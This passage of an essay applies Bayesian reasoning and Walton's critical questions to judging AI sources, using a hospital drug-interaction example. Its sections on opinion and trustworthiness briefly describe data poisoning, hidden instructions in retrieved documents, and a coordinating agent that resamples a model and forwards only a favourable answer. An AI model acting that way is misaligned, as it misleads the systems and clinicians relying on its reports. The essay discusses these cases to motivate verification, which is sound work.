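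The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the source makes such a claim when the claim is true with how often it does so when the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 0.5 probability that the two drugs are safe together, which is odds of 1. The pharmacology model labels 90% of safe pairs and 20% of unsafe pairs "safe", so a "safe" label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and raises the probability of safety to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Now suppose the pair lies outside the model's field, where it labels 70% of safe pairs and 50% of unsafe pairs "safe". The label then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and raises the probability to only about 0.58.

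The same verdict can lead to very different beliefs, depending on the starting probability. If the assistant began with a 0.1 probability that the drugs were safe together, because drugs of these two types usually interact badly, a ratio of 4.5 would raise it to about 0.33. The appeal is strong if "significantly more likely" means a large increase, since the probability of safety would have more than tripled. It fails if the phrase means that the drugs are probably safe together, since they would still probably be unsafe.

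Accuracy alone can also mislead. In a hospital where 90% of drug pairs are safe, a system that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. But its answer provides no evidence, because it gives the same one for dangerous pairs, which makes its likelihood ratio 1. Lumer's percentage for this system would be 90, and a belief of 0.9 would be correct, but only because 90% of pairs are safe to begin with. The Cook County figures are similarly incomplete. Doctors recognized 75% of heart attacks, but a patient can't judge how worried to be by the diagnosis unless she also knows how often they diagnosed heart attacks in people who weren't having one.

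The ratio can also describe Pollock's two kinds of defeat in numbers. An undercutter moves the message's ratio towards 1, so belief returns towards its level before the message. A rebuttal is further evidence with its own ratio, which is below 1, and it can push belief below that earlier level.

### The critical questions as variables

A Bayesian network can connect a likelihood ratio, which describes the source as a whole, to critical questions, which concern particular features of the source. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) turns an earlier scheme-based treatment of the argument into such a network, with the expert's expertise and trustworthiness as its central considerations.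 Expertise affects whether the source's beliefs are accurate, and trustworthiness affects whether the source reports them honestly.

*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) uses this model to simulate election campaigns, with probabilities that an earlier study obtained from US voters. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper's table, and the last two follow from Bayes' theorem.

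| Source | Asserts the claim if true | Asserts the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The voters' figures in the bottom row are oddly reversed. A dishonest expert's word should count heavily against a claim, while the word of a dishonest source who knows nothing should be close to worthless, because that source doesn't know the truth and so can't reliably say the opposite. The figures describe how people see politicians, and a hospital shouldn't copy them as a standard for its assistant.

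A listener who is unsure what kind of source it has can average over the rows. If the assistant gives expertise and trustworthiness a probability of 0.9 each, and treats them as independent, the ratio is about 2.7 and its belief is 0.73. If it then learns that the pharmacology model has little experience with pairs of drugs and lowers expertise to 0.3, the ratio falls to about 1.5 and its belief to 0.61. If the listener knows nothing about the source and sets both probabilities to 0.5, the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the report should hardly change the listener's belief.

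The same method applies to Walton's other questions. The figures below are invented for the drug case. Each row changes one thing about a source that otherwise says "safe" for 90% of safe pairs and 20% of unsafe ones.

| Question | Bad answer | "Safe" if safe | "Safe" if unsafe | Ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Its past verdicts were often wrong | 75% | 40% | 1.9 | 0.65 |
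| Field | It was built for single drugs | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| Opinion | The coordinating agent turns half of its other verdicts into "safe" | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| Trustworthiness | The drug's manufacturer built it to favour "safe" | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Backup evidence | It relied only on chemical resemblance | 80% | 45% | 1.8 | 0.64 |

The consistency question works differently because another expert's opinion is separate evidence with its own ratio. The two ratios can simply be multiplied only if the experts' errors are independent.

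The backup evidence row partly addresses Wagemans's complaint that the question accepts a bare "yes". Better evidence makes the source less likely to call a dangerous pair "safe", so the answer becomes a matter of degree. The trustworthiness row shows that a warning from the manufacturer's system is worth taking seriously, even though its reassurance means little. The system labels only 5% of safe pairs "unsafe", compared with 20% of unsafe ones, so a warning has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers belief that the pair is safe from 0.5 to 0.2.

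In *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument*, Pei and Chin (2022) object that theorists drew up these questions without enough attention to research on expert performance. They rebuild Walton's questions around the conditions that make experts reliable and put the result into a Bayesian network. One condition is how regular the subject is. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet decades ahead because its orbit is regular, while an economist with equally good credentials may fail to forecast next year's growth. The model therefore accounts for Seidel's point about difficult fields. They leave trustworthiness out of the network for simplicity but note that it would be easy to add.

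### Do people reason this way?

Harris and colleagues ran two experiments in which people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert endorsed it. The ratings were broadly consistent with the researchers' network. Young and de‐Wit (2025) report in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* that such models had explained 80 to 90% of the variation in average ratings between experimental conditions.

Young and de‐Wit tested their own network, which replaces trustworthiness with political bias. In their first study, 145 British participants read short dialogues in which James tells Anne what somebody said about a new government policy. The source was either a construction worker or the head of a policy research institute, and was neutral, pro-government or anti-government. Participants rated each source's expertise and bias, and said how confident Anne should be that the policy was beneficial. The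 researchers fed each participant's ratings into the network and compared its predictions with the participant's answers.

The network's predictions explained 95% of the variation in average answers between conditions, but only a little over a third of the variation in individual answers (a correlation of 0.61). The network also correctly predicted that biased sources would be more persuasive when they spoke against their own side. Models that treat a source as equally likely to mislead whatever it says can't produce this effect.

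People also revise their opinion of a source after hearing what it says. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants to rate a source's reliability before and after reading a claim from it. In one example, Michael, a drug addict, recommends valium for a severe cough. Young and de‐Wit report that participants lowered their ratings when the claim was implausible.

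A Bayesian network does the same. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.1 that the drugs are safe together, 0.9 that the pharmacology model is an expert, and 0.9 that it is trustworthy. With the voters' figures, the verdict "safe" raises the probability of safety to 0.23 and lowers the probabilities of expertise and trustworthiness to 0.86 and 0.82. The conflict reduces the assistant's confidence in both its background information and the source, so it doesn't have to choose between them.

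These experiments test whether people combine their impressions of a source in a roughly Bayesian way, not whether those impressions are accurate. Someone who mistakes a fraud for an expert can apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still become confident in a false claim.

### What the numbers add, and what they require

A checklist can show that the pharmacology model has a good record and is working slightly outside its field, but not whether the assistant should approve the drugs. The Bayesian account combines the checklist answers into one probability, which the assistant can compare with a threshold set by the stakes. Suppose a harmful combination is 20 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Approval then makes sense only if the probability of safety is above 20/21, or about 0.95. If the model's verdict raises that probability to only 0.82, the assistant should refer the case to a pharmacist,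 even though the verdict is good evidence.

The inputs are hard to get. The assistant needs a starting probability and two rates for the source, and the coordinating agent's message contains none of them. The rate of false reassurance is especially hard to find, because somebody has to test the source on pairs already known to be dangerous. If a hospital tried ten such pairs and the model called two of them safe, the estimated rate would be 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%. If the model also called 90% of safe pairs safe, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 36. The ten pairs might also be a poor guide to the present case, because the patient's kidneys are failing.

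A model that invented the missing figures could calculate an exact probability, but the result would be no better founded than a guess. It can still make the ratio's comparison without numbers by considering how likely the source would have been to answer "safe" if the drugs were dangerous together. A system that checks a complete database of known interactions would probably have warned of the danger, whereas one that answers "safe" whenever it finds no record might have answered "safe" anyway.

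## The critical questions when the expert is an AI system

Walton devised his critical questions for human experts, and the first premise of his scheme is that the source is an expert. Some philosophers deny that any AI system can be an expert. If they are right, the hospital assistant could dismiss the pharmacology model's conclusion without checking anything else about it.

### Whether an AI system can be an expert

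Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the usual argument that language models can't be authorities. An authority on a subject must know or understand far more about it than a novice does, but knowledge requires belief, and language models have no beliefs. The philosopher Rico Hauswald replies that people's dealings with language models closely resemble novices' dealings with experts. Mizrahi reports that Hauswald sees three ways to resolve the conflict: deny the models authority, grant them beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, a user may defer to a system if its outputs indicate the truth so reliably that she should believe what they suggest.

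Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. The objection matters less to a receiving model than to a philosopher, since tree rings are good evidence. But tree rings are evidence about only a few things, while a language model will answer questions on almost any subject in the same fluent tone, so its reliability on one subject shows little about its reliability on another.

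Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy isn't enough for expertise, which also requires a kind of understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They allow that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A pharmacist who uses the pharmacology model well might form such a hybrid with it.

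Mizrahi offers two further arguments. One is that if language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without concern for its truth, their outputs deserve no epistemic respect. Hauswald's response in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" This is a good question, because a thermometer's readings are usually correct even though it has no concern for truth.

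Mizrahi also argues that language models can't take responsibility for what they produce. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop this idea using the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defending it with reasons. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. The child doesn't understand what the words commit her to, so she can't really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything, and that their outputs justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

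This conclusion is too strong. A sensible parent would still look in the kitchen, because a two-year-old is more likely to say that the house is on fire when there is smoke than when there isn't. Her words are evidence even though nobody can hold her accountable for them. Accountability helps indirectly, by giving somebody a reason to find and correct a system's errors. Understanding also helps indirectly, because a source that understands why two drugs interact is more likely to notice when a patient is an exception.

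For the purposes of Walton's scheme, "E is an expert in D" can mean that E's claims in D are reliably true. The hospital can test that without deciding whether the pharmacology model has beliefs.

### What each view recommends

People who accept AI systems as authorities disagree about how far a listener should defer to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes a view he calls AI preemptionism, on which the listener replaces her own reasons with the system's verdict. The argument for it is that if a source is more reliable than the listener, mixing in her own judgment can only make her less accurate.

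This argument leaves out that the assistant's own judgment can help it identify which verdicts are less reliable, even when it doesn't change which answer is more likely. Suppose half of all drug pairs are safe, the pharmacology model is right about 90% of safe pairs and 90% of dangerous ones, the assistant judging alone is right about 70% of each, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' theorem, if both call a pair safe, the odds that it is safe are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1. If the assistant disagrees with a "safe" verdict, the odds are only 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1. The pharmacology model's answer is more likely to be right in both cases, so an assistant that weighs the two judgments correctly is still right 90% of the time. But if it needs odds of at least 20 to 1 to approve a combination, it can approve the pairs that both call safe and refer the disputed ones to a pharmacist. A preemptionist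 assistant would put every "safe" verdict at 9 to 1 and have to refer them all.

The preemptionist can still object that real listeners weigh evidence badly, and that two models trained on similar text rarely make independent errors. Lange rejects the view for different reasons. An authority may not have considered everything the listener knows, and users may assume that an AI system has because it is opaque and has a good record. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict also has nothing left to check the verdict against.

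Lange therefore recommends that users defer to a recognized AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He calls this a "total evidence" view, but it involves less weighing of evidence than the name suggests, because a user who finds none of the four conditions defers. Under his rule, the assistant's disagreement in the calculation above wouldn't count, since a judge who is right 70% of the time is not comparably reliable. It would count if the assistant knew about the patient's failing kidneys and the pharmacology model did not.

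The critics' views lead to different instructions. On Mizrahi's view, the assistant shouldn't believe that the drugs are safe just because the pharmacology model said so. On Sparrow and Flenady's view, it should look for a person or organization that accepts responsibility for the verdict, and on Ferrario and colleagues' view, it should look for a pharmacist who used the system competently. All of these instructions, including Lange's, require facts about the source that the coordinating agent's one-sentence message leaves out.

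### Restating the questions

Bell suggests a way to reason about AI sources without settling what they are. The listener treats the system as if it were a human testifier, then checks whether any difference between humans and AI systems would affect the question at hand. Some kinds of evidence, such as a track record, apply to both, while others apply to only one, since a current system can't be sincere and a human expert has no training data that somebody could alter.

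The table applies this method to five of Walton's questions. The remaining question, consistency with other experts, raises separate problems when those experts are also AI systems.

| Question | Restated for an AI source | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How often have its claims of this kind been correct? | Results of evaluations on cases with known answers |
| Field | Do those results cover this kind of case and this version? | Results by type of case; version identifiers |
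| Opinion | Did the system produce this claim, and in reply to what? | Logs of every query and response |
| Trustworthiness | Has training, a deployer's interest or tampering skewed its answers? | Ownership and training records; matched tests; records of changes |
| Backup evidence | Can anyone check its reasons, and did they produce the answer? | Provenance records; tests that remove the cited evidence |

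### Expertise

A professional title is evidence of a person's expertise because someone had to examine her before she could use it. But a developer can make a "specialist pharmacology model" by adding the sentence "You are an expert pharmacologist" before a general-purpose chatbot's input. This role prompt may change the chatbot's vocabulary and even improve some answers, but the title alone is not evidence that the model has expertise in pharmacology.

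Evaluation results are much better evidence, and they are easier to get for an AI system than for a person. A hospital could test a model overnight on a thousand dangerous drug pairs, an exam no pharmacist would sit. If the model called 200 of them safe, the hospital could estimate that it wrongly calls dangerous pairs safe roughly 18% to 23% of the time, a far narrower range than a test on ten pairs would give. But if the pairs and their answers appeared in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than an ability to judge new pairs.

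Marchal and colleagues want developers to agree on competence thresholds for each domain before deploying such systems widely, and to test the systems under expert supervision and on deliberately difficult cases. They also want tests of whether a system can distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. A label such as "inferred from chemical structure" on a pharmacology model's verdict would answer part of the backup evidence question.

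The expertise question is hard to answer when a drug is new. If nobody yet knows which combinations with it are dangerous, we can't check whether the model has judged them correctly. Marchal and colleagues consider the same problem for systems that surpass human experts, and suggest judging whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent. These checks help, but a consistent argument can start from a false assumption about how the body breaks the drug down. The model's record on older drugs is still relevant, though less so the more the new drug differs from them.

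### Field

People who are good at one task tend to have related abilities. A pharmacist who can judge drug interactions in healthy adults can usually at least recognize that kidney failure changes the problem. An AI system's abilities may vary sharply between tasks that look similar, so a broad label like "pharmacology" describes its field poorly.

An average score can hide this variation. Suppose a hospital tests the pharmacology model on 1,000 cases, 900 with healthy kidneys and 100 with failing ones. The model gets 882 of the first group right and 68 of the second. It is 95% accurate overall, but 68% accurate for patients like the doctor's. The assistant therefore needs results for the relevant type of case, and those results may be uncertain if few such cases were tested.

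The results also have to come from the same system that gave the verdict. A provider can replace a model with a new version under the same product name, and the new version may lose abilities as well as gain them. Even an unchanged model can become outdated when researchers discover a new interaction. Marchal and colleagues therefore want evaluations to test whether a system keeps its knowledge accurate over time, including whether it revises related beliefs when it learns a new fact. For example, if a trial shows that a drug blocks a certain liver enzyme, the model should reconsider every drug that the enzyme breaks down.

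Suppose the provider updates the pharmacology model on Monday and the verdict arrives on Tuesday. The old version had an excellent record with kidney patients, and the new one scores higher overall, but nobody has tested it on those patients. If the versions share most of their training, the old record is some evidence about the new one, but the assistant can't give it full weight. It's best to rerun the kidney cases on the new version, which takes far less effort than re-examining a human specialist. If there is no time for that, the assistant should treat the verdict as coming from a promising but partly untested source.

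### Opinion

The coordinating agent might have shortened the pharmacology model's report, combined it with another source's or invented it. A log of the original response would show whether any of these happened. The assistant also needs to see the query, because "no" is reassuring as an answer to "Is this combination dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys?" but much less so as an answer to "Does the database list an interaction?"

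A cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, lets an assistant confirm that a message came from a particular system and that nobody changed it on the way. It doesn't show that the message is true, but it does let the assistant trace an error to the system that sent it.

Language models create an unusual difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the pharmacology model has a 20% chance of calling a certain dangerous pair "safe" each time, independently of its earlier answers. If the coordinating agent asks five times, the chance of at least one "safe" is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The agent could then forward only that response, with a genuine signature confirming that the pharmacology model produced it, even though the model usually gives the opposite answer. To catch this, the assistant needs a log of every query,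 including those whose answers the agent discarded.

### Trustworthiness

A listener who doubts a human expert's honesty considers the expert's character and what the expert stands to gain. An AI system's answers, however, can be skewed without any intention to deceive. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, therefore describes deceptive behaviour in terms of function and reliability, without assuming that a model has mental states or moral intent. The assistant can likewise look for influences that would make the pharmacology model output "safe" too often.

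Training is one such influence. Kubsch, citing Marchal and colleagues, observes that training a model towards what readers prefer produces fluent, confident text even when the content is wrong. If a developer rewarded the pharmacology model for answers that doctors rated highly, and doctors preferred to hear that they could prescribe, the model might learn to reassure them. The deployer's commercial interests could have a similar effect by shaping the training data or instructions.

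Records of who built the system and what its training rewarded can reveal a reason for bias, but a test can show whether the bias exists. For example, the hospital could submit the same cases twice, once with a drug's brand name and once with its generic name. The drug is the same, so a model that rates it "safe" more often under the manufacturer's brand name is favouring the brand. This test would miss a bias that applies equally to both names.

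Tampering is a different problem because it can suddenly make a reliable source unreliable. Marchal and colleagues warn that attackers can insert misleading data into the collections models search, or hide instructions in documents models retrieve. Suppose someone deletes the record of a dangerous interaction from the drug database. The pharmacology model searches the database, finds nothing and reports "no interaction found". Its version identifier is still correct, its evaluation results are excellent and its signature is valid. Only a record of changes to the database, or a comparison with an independent copy, would reveal the deletion. Evidence of trustworthiness therefore has to cover the data and tools the model used as well as the model itself.

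### Backup evidence

Hila (2025) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models can reliably pass on information that others have justified, but have no reflective justification of their own. If so, the assistant should ask what justifies the safety verdict. The answer might be a trial report, a database entry or a repeatable calculation.

A citation is only part of an answer. Kubsch cites a check that found 44.5% of the references were fabricated in research proposals a frontier model drafted without grounding in the literature. He points out that an invented reference looks exactly like a real one, so a reader has to check it like any other claim. The assistant should at least confirm that the trial exists, tested these two drugs together and included patients with poor kidney function.

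The cited evidence may also have had no influence on the verdict. Marchal and colleagues say that the reasoning steps current models write out can be plausible explanations for an answer the model had already reached. They want systems to provide an audit trail on request, including the evidence and tools used, the standards for selecting sources, the weight given to conflicting evidence, and the conditions that would overturn the conclusion. For example, "safe at normal doses unless kidney function is below half of normal" would help the assistant far more than "safe".

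A provenance record can show which documents the pharmacology model retrieved before it answered, but not whether it relied on them. A better test is to remove the cited trial, or reverse its result, and run the model again. If the answer changes, the trial probably influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the trial or had enough other evidence to reach the same conclusion.

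Suppose the trial is real and supports the verdict, but the model would have said "safe" whatever the trial had found. If the assistant can read and understand the trial, this hardly matters, because the trial itself supports the claim. If it can't, it has to rely on the model's reading, and it has no reason to trust the reading of a model that would have reported any result as reassuring. Faithful reasoning therefore matters most when the assistant is least able to check the evidence itself.

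### Making AI sources assessable

Much of this evidence doesn't exist for most AI systems, or only the developer has it. Marchal and colleagues compare AI systems with human experts, whose credibility depends partly on institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They propose technical infrastructure that would serve some of the same functions for AI agents.

Each agent would carry verifiable credentials, which might identify its owner or developer, its model version and the main data used to train it. Signed provenance chains would record who created a piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority. When one agent queried another, a standard log would store the exact query, its purpose and the sender's credentials. The second agent would sign its reply and include a summary of how it reached its answer, including its sources and how it weighed them.

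In the hospital, credentials would help answer the field question and logs the opinion question. The process summary would be relevant to the backup evidence question, but unless somebody could test it, it would be one more claim by the pharmacology model. None of these records would establish expertise without evaluation results. Marchal and colleagues would also test whether receiving models detect faults such as a broken chain of signatures, and whether they then reject the information or warn the user.

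If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third "verifier" agent could examine the logs of both, but relying on its verdict would be another appeal to expertise. Kubsch describes the same regress for people who ask one model to check another, because each check produces another output that somebody has to accept or reject. The regress is less of a problem if it ends in a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as verifying a signature or comparing a quoted sentence with the original report.

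The proposals also have drawbacks. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records of identity and authorship could enable surveillance, and that logging every exchange would be difficult at scale. They also cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it gave one. A receiving model can read a long audit trail faster than a doctor can, but it might also trust another system more just because it provided one.

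### Whether there is anything to be vigilant about

Kubsch makes the more fundamental objection that the usual tools of source vigilance fail with a language model in an ordinary chat, because "nothing real remains for them to grip". A listener can judge a human speaker by her identity, interests, reputation and past accuracy, and can trace a claim back to whoever first made it. The model has no reputation at stake, and its answer draws on more sources than the model can identify and gives the listener nothing to follow up. People then tend to imagine an expert behind the confident prose and judge that expert. Kubsch concludes that they have to evaluate the content of the message instead.

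The objection is right about reputation and about the coordinating agent's message, which contains little more than a flattering label, but it doesn't apply to every AI source. Bell lists track record as a property that humans and AI systems fully share, and observes that past accuracy, bias and agreement with others bear on whether any source is likely to be right. A named version of a pharmacology model, with published test results and complete logs, would give a listener more to examine than most human experts do.

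Kubsch's alternative is also limited in the drug case, because the assistant can't judge the content well enough for its judgment to replace the study. He recommends that a reader who can't evaluate a claim take it to someone who can, or leave it uncertain. For the assistant, that means asking the coordinating agent for the missing evidence or referring the case to a pharmacist.

The objection does give a reason to change who must supply the evidence. In Carneades, a source's unreliability is an exception, so the assistant would have to prove it. But the developer and the deployer hold most of the relevant records, which the assistant may be unable to access. For an unfamiliar AI system, it makes more sense to treat reliability as an ordinary premise that the proponent must support. Lange similarly requires an AI authority to show sustained accuracy in its domain, undergo continuing checks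 and give users the means to notice when they should stop deferring. He thinks few current systems would easily meet this standard, although some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

By that standard, the assistant shouldn't approve the drug combination based only on the pharmacology model's assessment if the coordinating agent can't supply a version number, relevant test results or the original report.

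## When agreement between AI systems counts as evidence

Walton's consistency question is whether a claim agrees with what other experts say. Such agreement supports the claim only to the extent that the sources could have made their mistakes separately. Suppose the assistant asks whether other experts agree, and the coordinating agent replies that a second system, an interactions model from another company, also rates the two drugs "safe together". This could be a second expert opinion, but if the interactions model only looked up the pharmacology model's verdict, the assistant has no new evidence.

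### Two sources that agree

The pharmacology model labels 90% of safe pairs and 20% of dangerous pairs "safe", so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises a starting probability of 0.5 to about 0.82. Suppose the interactions model has the same two rates. Its verdict then adds a further ratio, which depends on how likely it was to say "safe" once the pharmacology model had said so:

$$\frac{P(\text{second says safe} \mid \text{pair is safe, first says safe})}{P(\text{second says safe} \mid \text{pair is dangerous, first says safe})}$$

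- **Independent judgment.** The first verdict makes no difference to the second, so the added ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The odds become 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and the probability of safety is 20.25/21.25, or about 0.95.
- **Pure copying.** The second system says "safe" whether or not the pair is dangerous, so the added ratio is 1/1 = 1. The probability stays at 0.82.
- **Copying 60% of the time.** For a safe pair, the chance of a second "safe" is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. For a dangerous pair it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The added ratio is 0.96/0.68, or about 1.41, so the odds become about 6.35 and the probability about 0.86.

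The assistant needs odds of at least 20 to 1 to approve a combination. Two independent verdicts are just enough to reach those odds, but the partly copied pair leaves them far lower. The third calculation also applies if the assistant doesn't know whether the interactions model copied and thinks there is a 60% chance that it did.

Unlike agreement, disagreement cannot come from copying. If the interactions model outputs "unsafe", it must have assessed the pair itself. Its warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, however often the model copies in other cases, and lowers the probability of safety from 0.82 to 0.36.

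### Why AI systems err together

In the simplest case, several agents agree because they are repeating one report. An orchestrator can give the same document to many agents, each of which summarizes it in its own words. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested the effect of counting such summaries as separate evidence. Language-model agents read short memos about a fictional company and estimated its revenue. A formula that treated the reports as independent then combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo, because the range had become much too narrow.

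Bara also proves that the reports alone can't generally show whether they are independent. If a source is right 70% of the time and a second report agrees with it, the claim has a probability of 0.70 if the second report is a copy and about 0.845 if it is independent. The two messages can be identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the messages can give the right answer in both. Comparing the wording doesn't solve the problem, because a filter that grouped reports by similar wording reacted strongly when Bara changed how the reports presented the evidence, but hardly at all when he quadrupled the number of underlying sources. Language models can also mistake repetition for support. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), copies of a single news report moved model judges towards "True".

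Systems can also share errors without seeing each other's answers. The pharmacology model and the interactions model might be the same base model with different role prompts. Or one might have been trained on the other's output, a practice called distillation, which can pass on mistakes along with knowledge. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same public text. If the standard references omit a dangerous interaction, both systems may label the drug combination safe.

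### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers on another 12,032. When both models in a pair got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. In the second set, which had more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too.

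Models agreed on more errors when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Different company names are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

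Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for accuracy because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. A hospital that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two systems with many of the same blind spots.

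A safety verdict has only two options, so two systems that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. The value of their agreement as evidence therefore depends on how often they are wrong about the same pair of drugs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this kind of overlap for models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on 400 comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means two judges err on exactly the same cases. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

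The table shows the drug case at these correlations, assuming that each system keeps its rates of 90% and 20% and that errors are equally correlated on safe and dangerous pairs. Copying 60% of the time is equivalent to a correlation of 0.6, close to what Hossain and colleagues found between leading models.

| Error correlation | Where it comes from | Both say "safe" if safe | Both say "safe" if dangerous | Belief after both agree |
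|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 81% | 4% | 0.95 |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open-weight one | 82% | 5% | 0.94 |
| 0.21 | Small open-weight models | 83% | 7% | 0.92 |
| 0.56 | Leading models from three companies | 86% | 13% | 0.87 |
| 1 | Pure copying | 90% | 20% | 0.82 |

The second row suggests pairing a leading model with a very different one, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A less accurate second source has a lower ratio of its own, which can cancel the benefit of its independence.

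For larger groups, researchers often convert the average correlation $\rho$ of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. By this formula, the ten open-weight judges that Hossain and colleagues studied were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The formula can still overstate the independence of a large group, because errors that are only weakly correlated in pairs can coincide across the whole group. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers attempted a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could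 be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Correlations between models' errors also vary widely from task to task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors over 62 tasks was only 0.12. A correlation measured on forecasting or on judging chatbot responses is therefore a poor guide to how correlated models' errors are on questions about drug interactions.

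### Did they reach this separately?

When AI sources agree, a model should ask whether they reached their conclusions separately, rather than just whether they agree. Part of the answer is in the logs, which would record whether the interactions model received the pharmacology model's verdict before giving its own.

The assistant also needs to know what evidence each system used. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives workable criteria. Two sources count as one if they republish the same press release, if one only paraphrases the other, or if both query the same dataset. They count as separate if they rest on different experiments, measurements or first-hand reporting, or if one adds its own verification. Similarly, the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical evidence, tells reviewers to link multiple reports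 of one study, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. If the two drug systems cite different papers about the same trial, the assistant should count those papers as evidence from one trial.

Separate documents can still share the same errors, since two datasets may cover the same unrepresentative patients. Records of origin can also be false or incomplete, and Bara points out that they can never rule out every hidden common cause.

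Some tests can detect whether two models share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two models' parameters, and its test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. Many commercial developers don't release their models' parameters. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can use one model's outputs instead, but it requires the other model's training data. Both tests can show that two models are related, but not that their errors are independent, because models trained separately on the same text may learn the same mistakes.

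The most direct evidence comes from testing both systems on the same cases with known answers. Suppose each calls 200 of 1,000 dangerous pairs "safe". If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 40 of those pairs. If both are instead wrong on 136, and both are right on 864 of 1,000 safe pairs, their joint verdict has a ratio of 864/136, or about 6.35, the same as in the 60% copying example. The hospital can use this ratio without knowing why the errors overlap, as long as the test includes patients like the doctor's, because two systems could make unrelated errors on healthy adults but the same errors on patients with failing kidneys.

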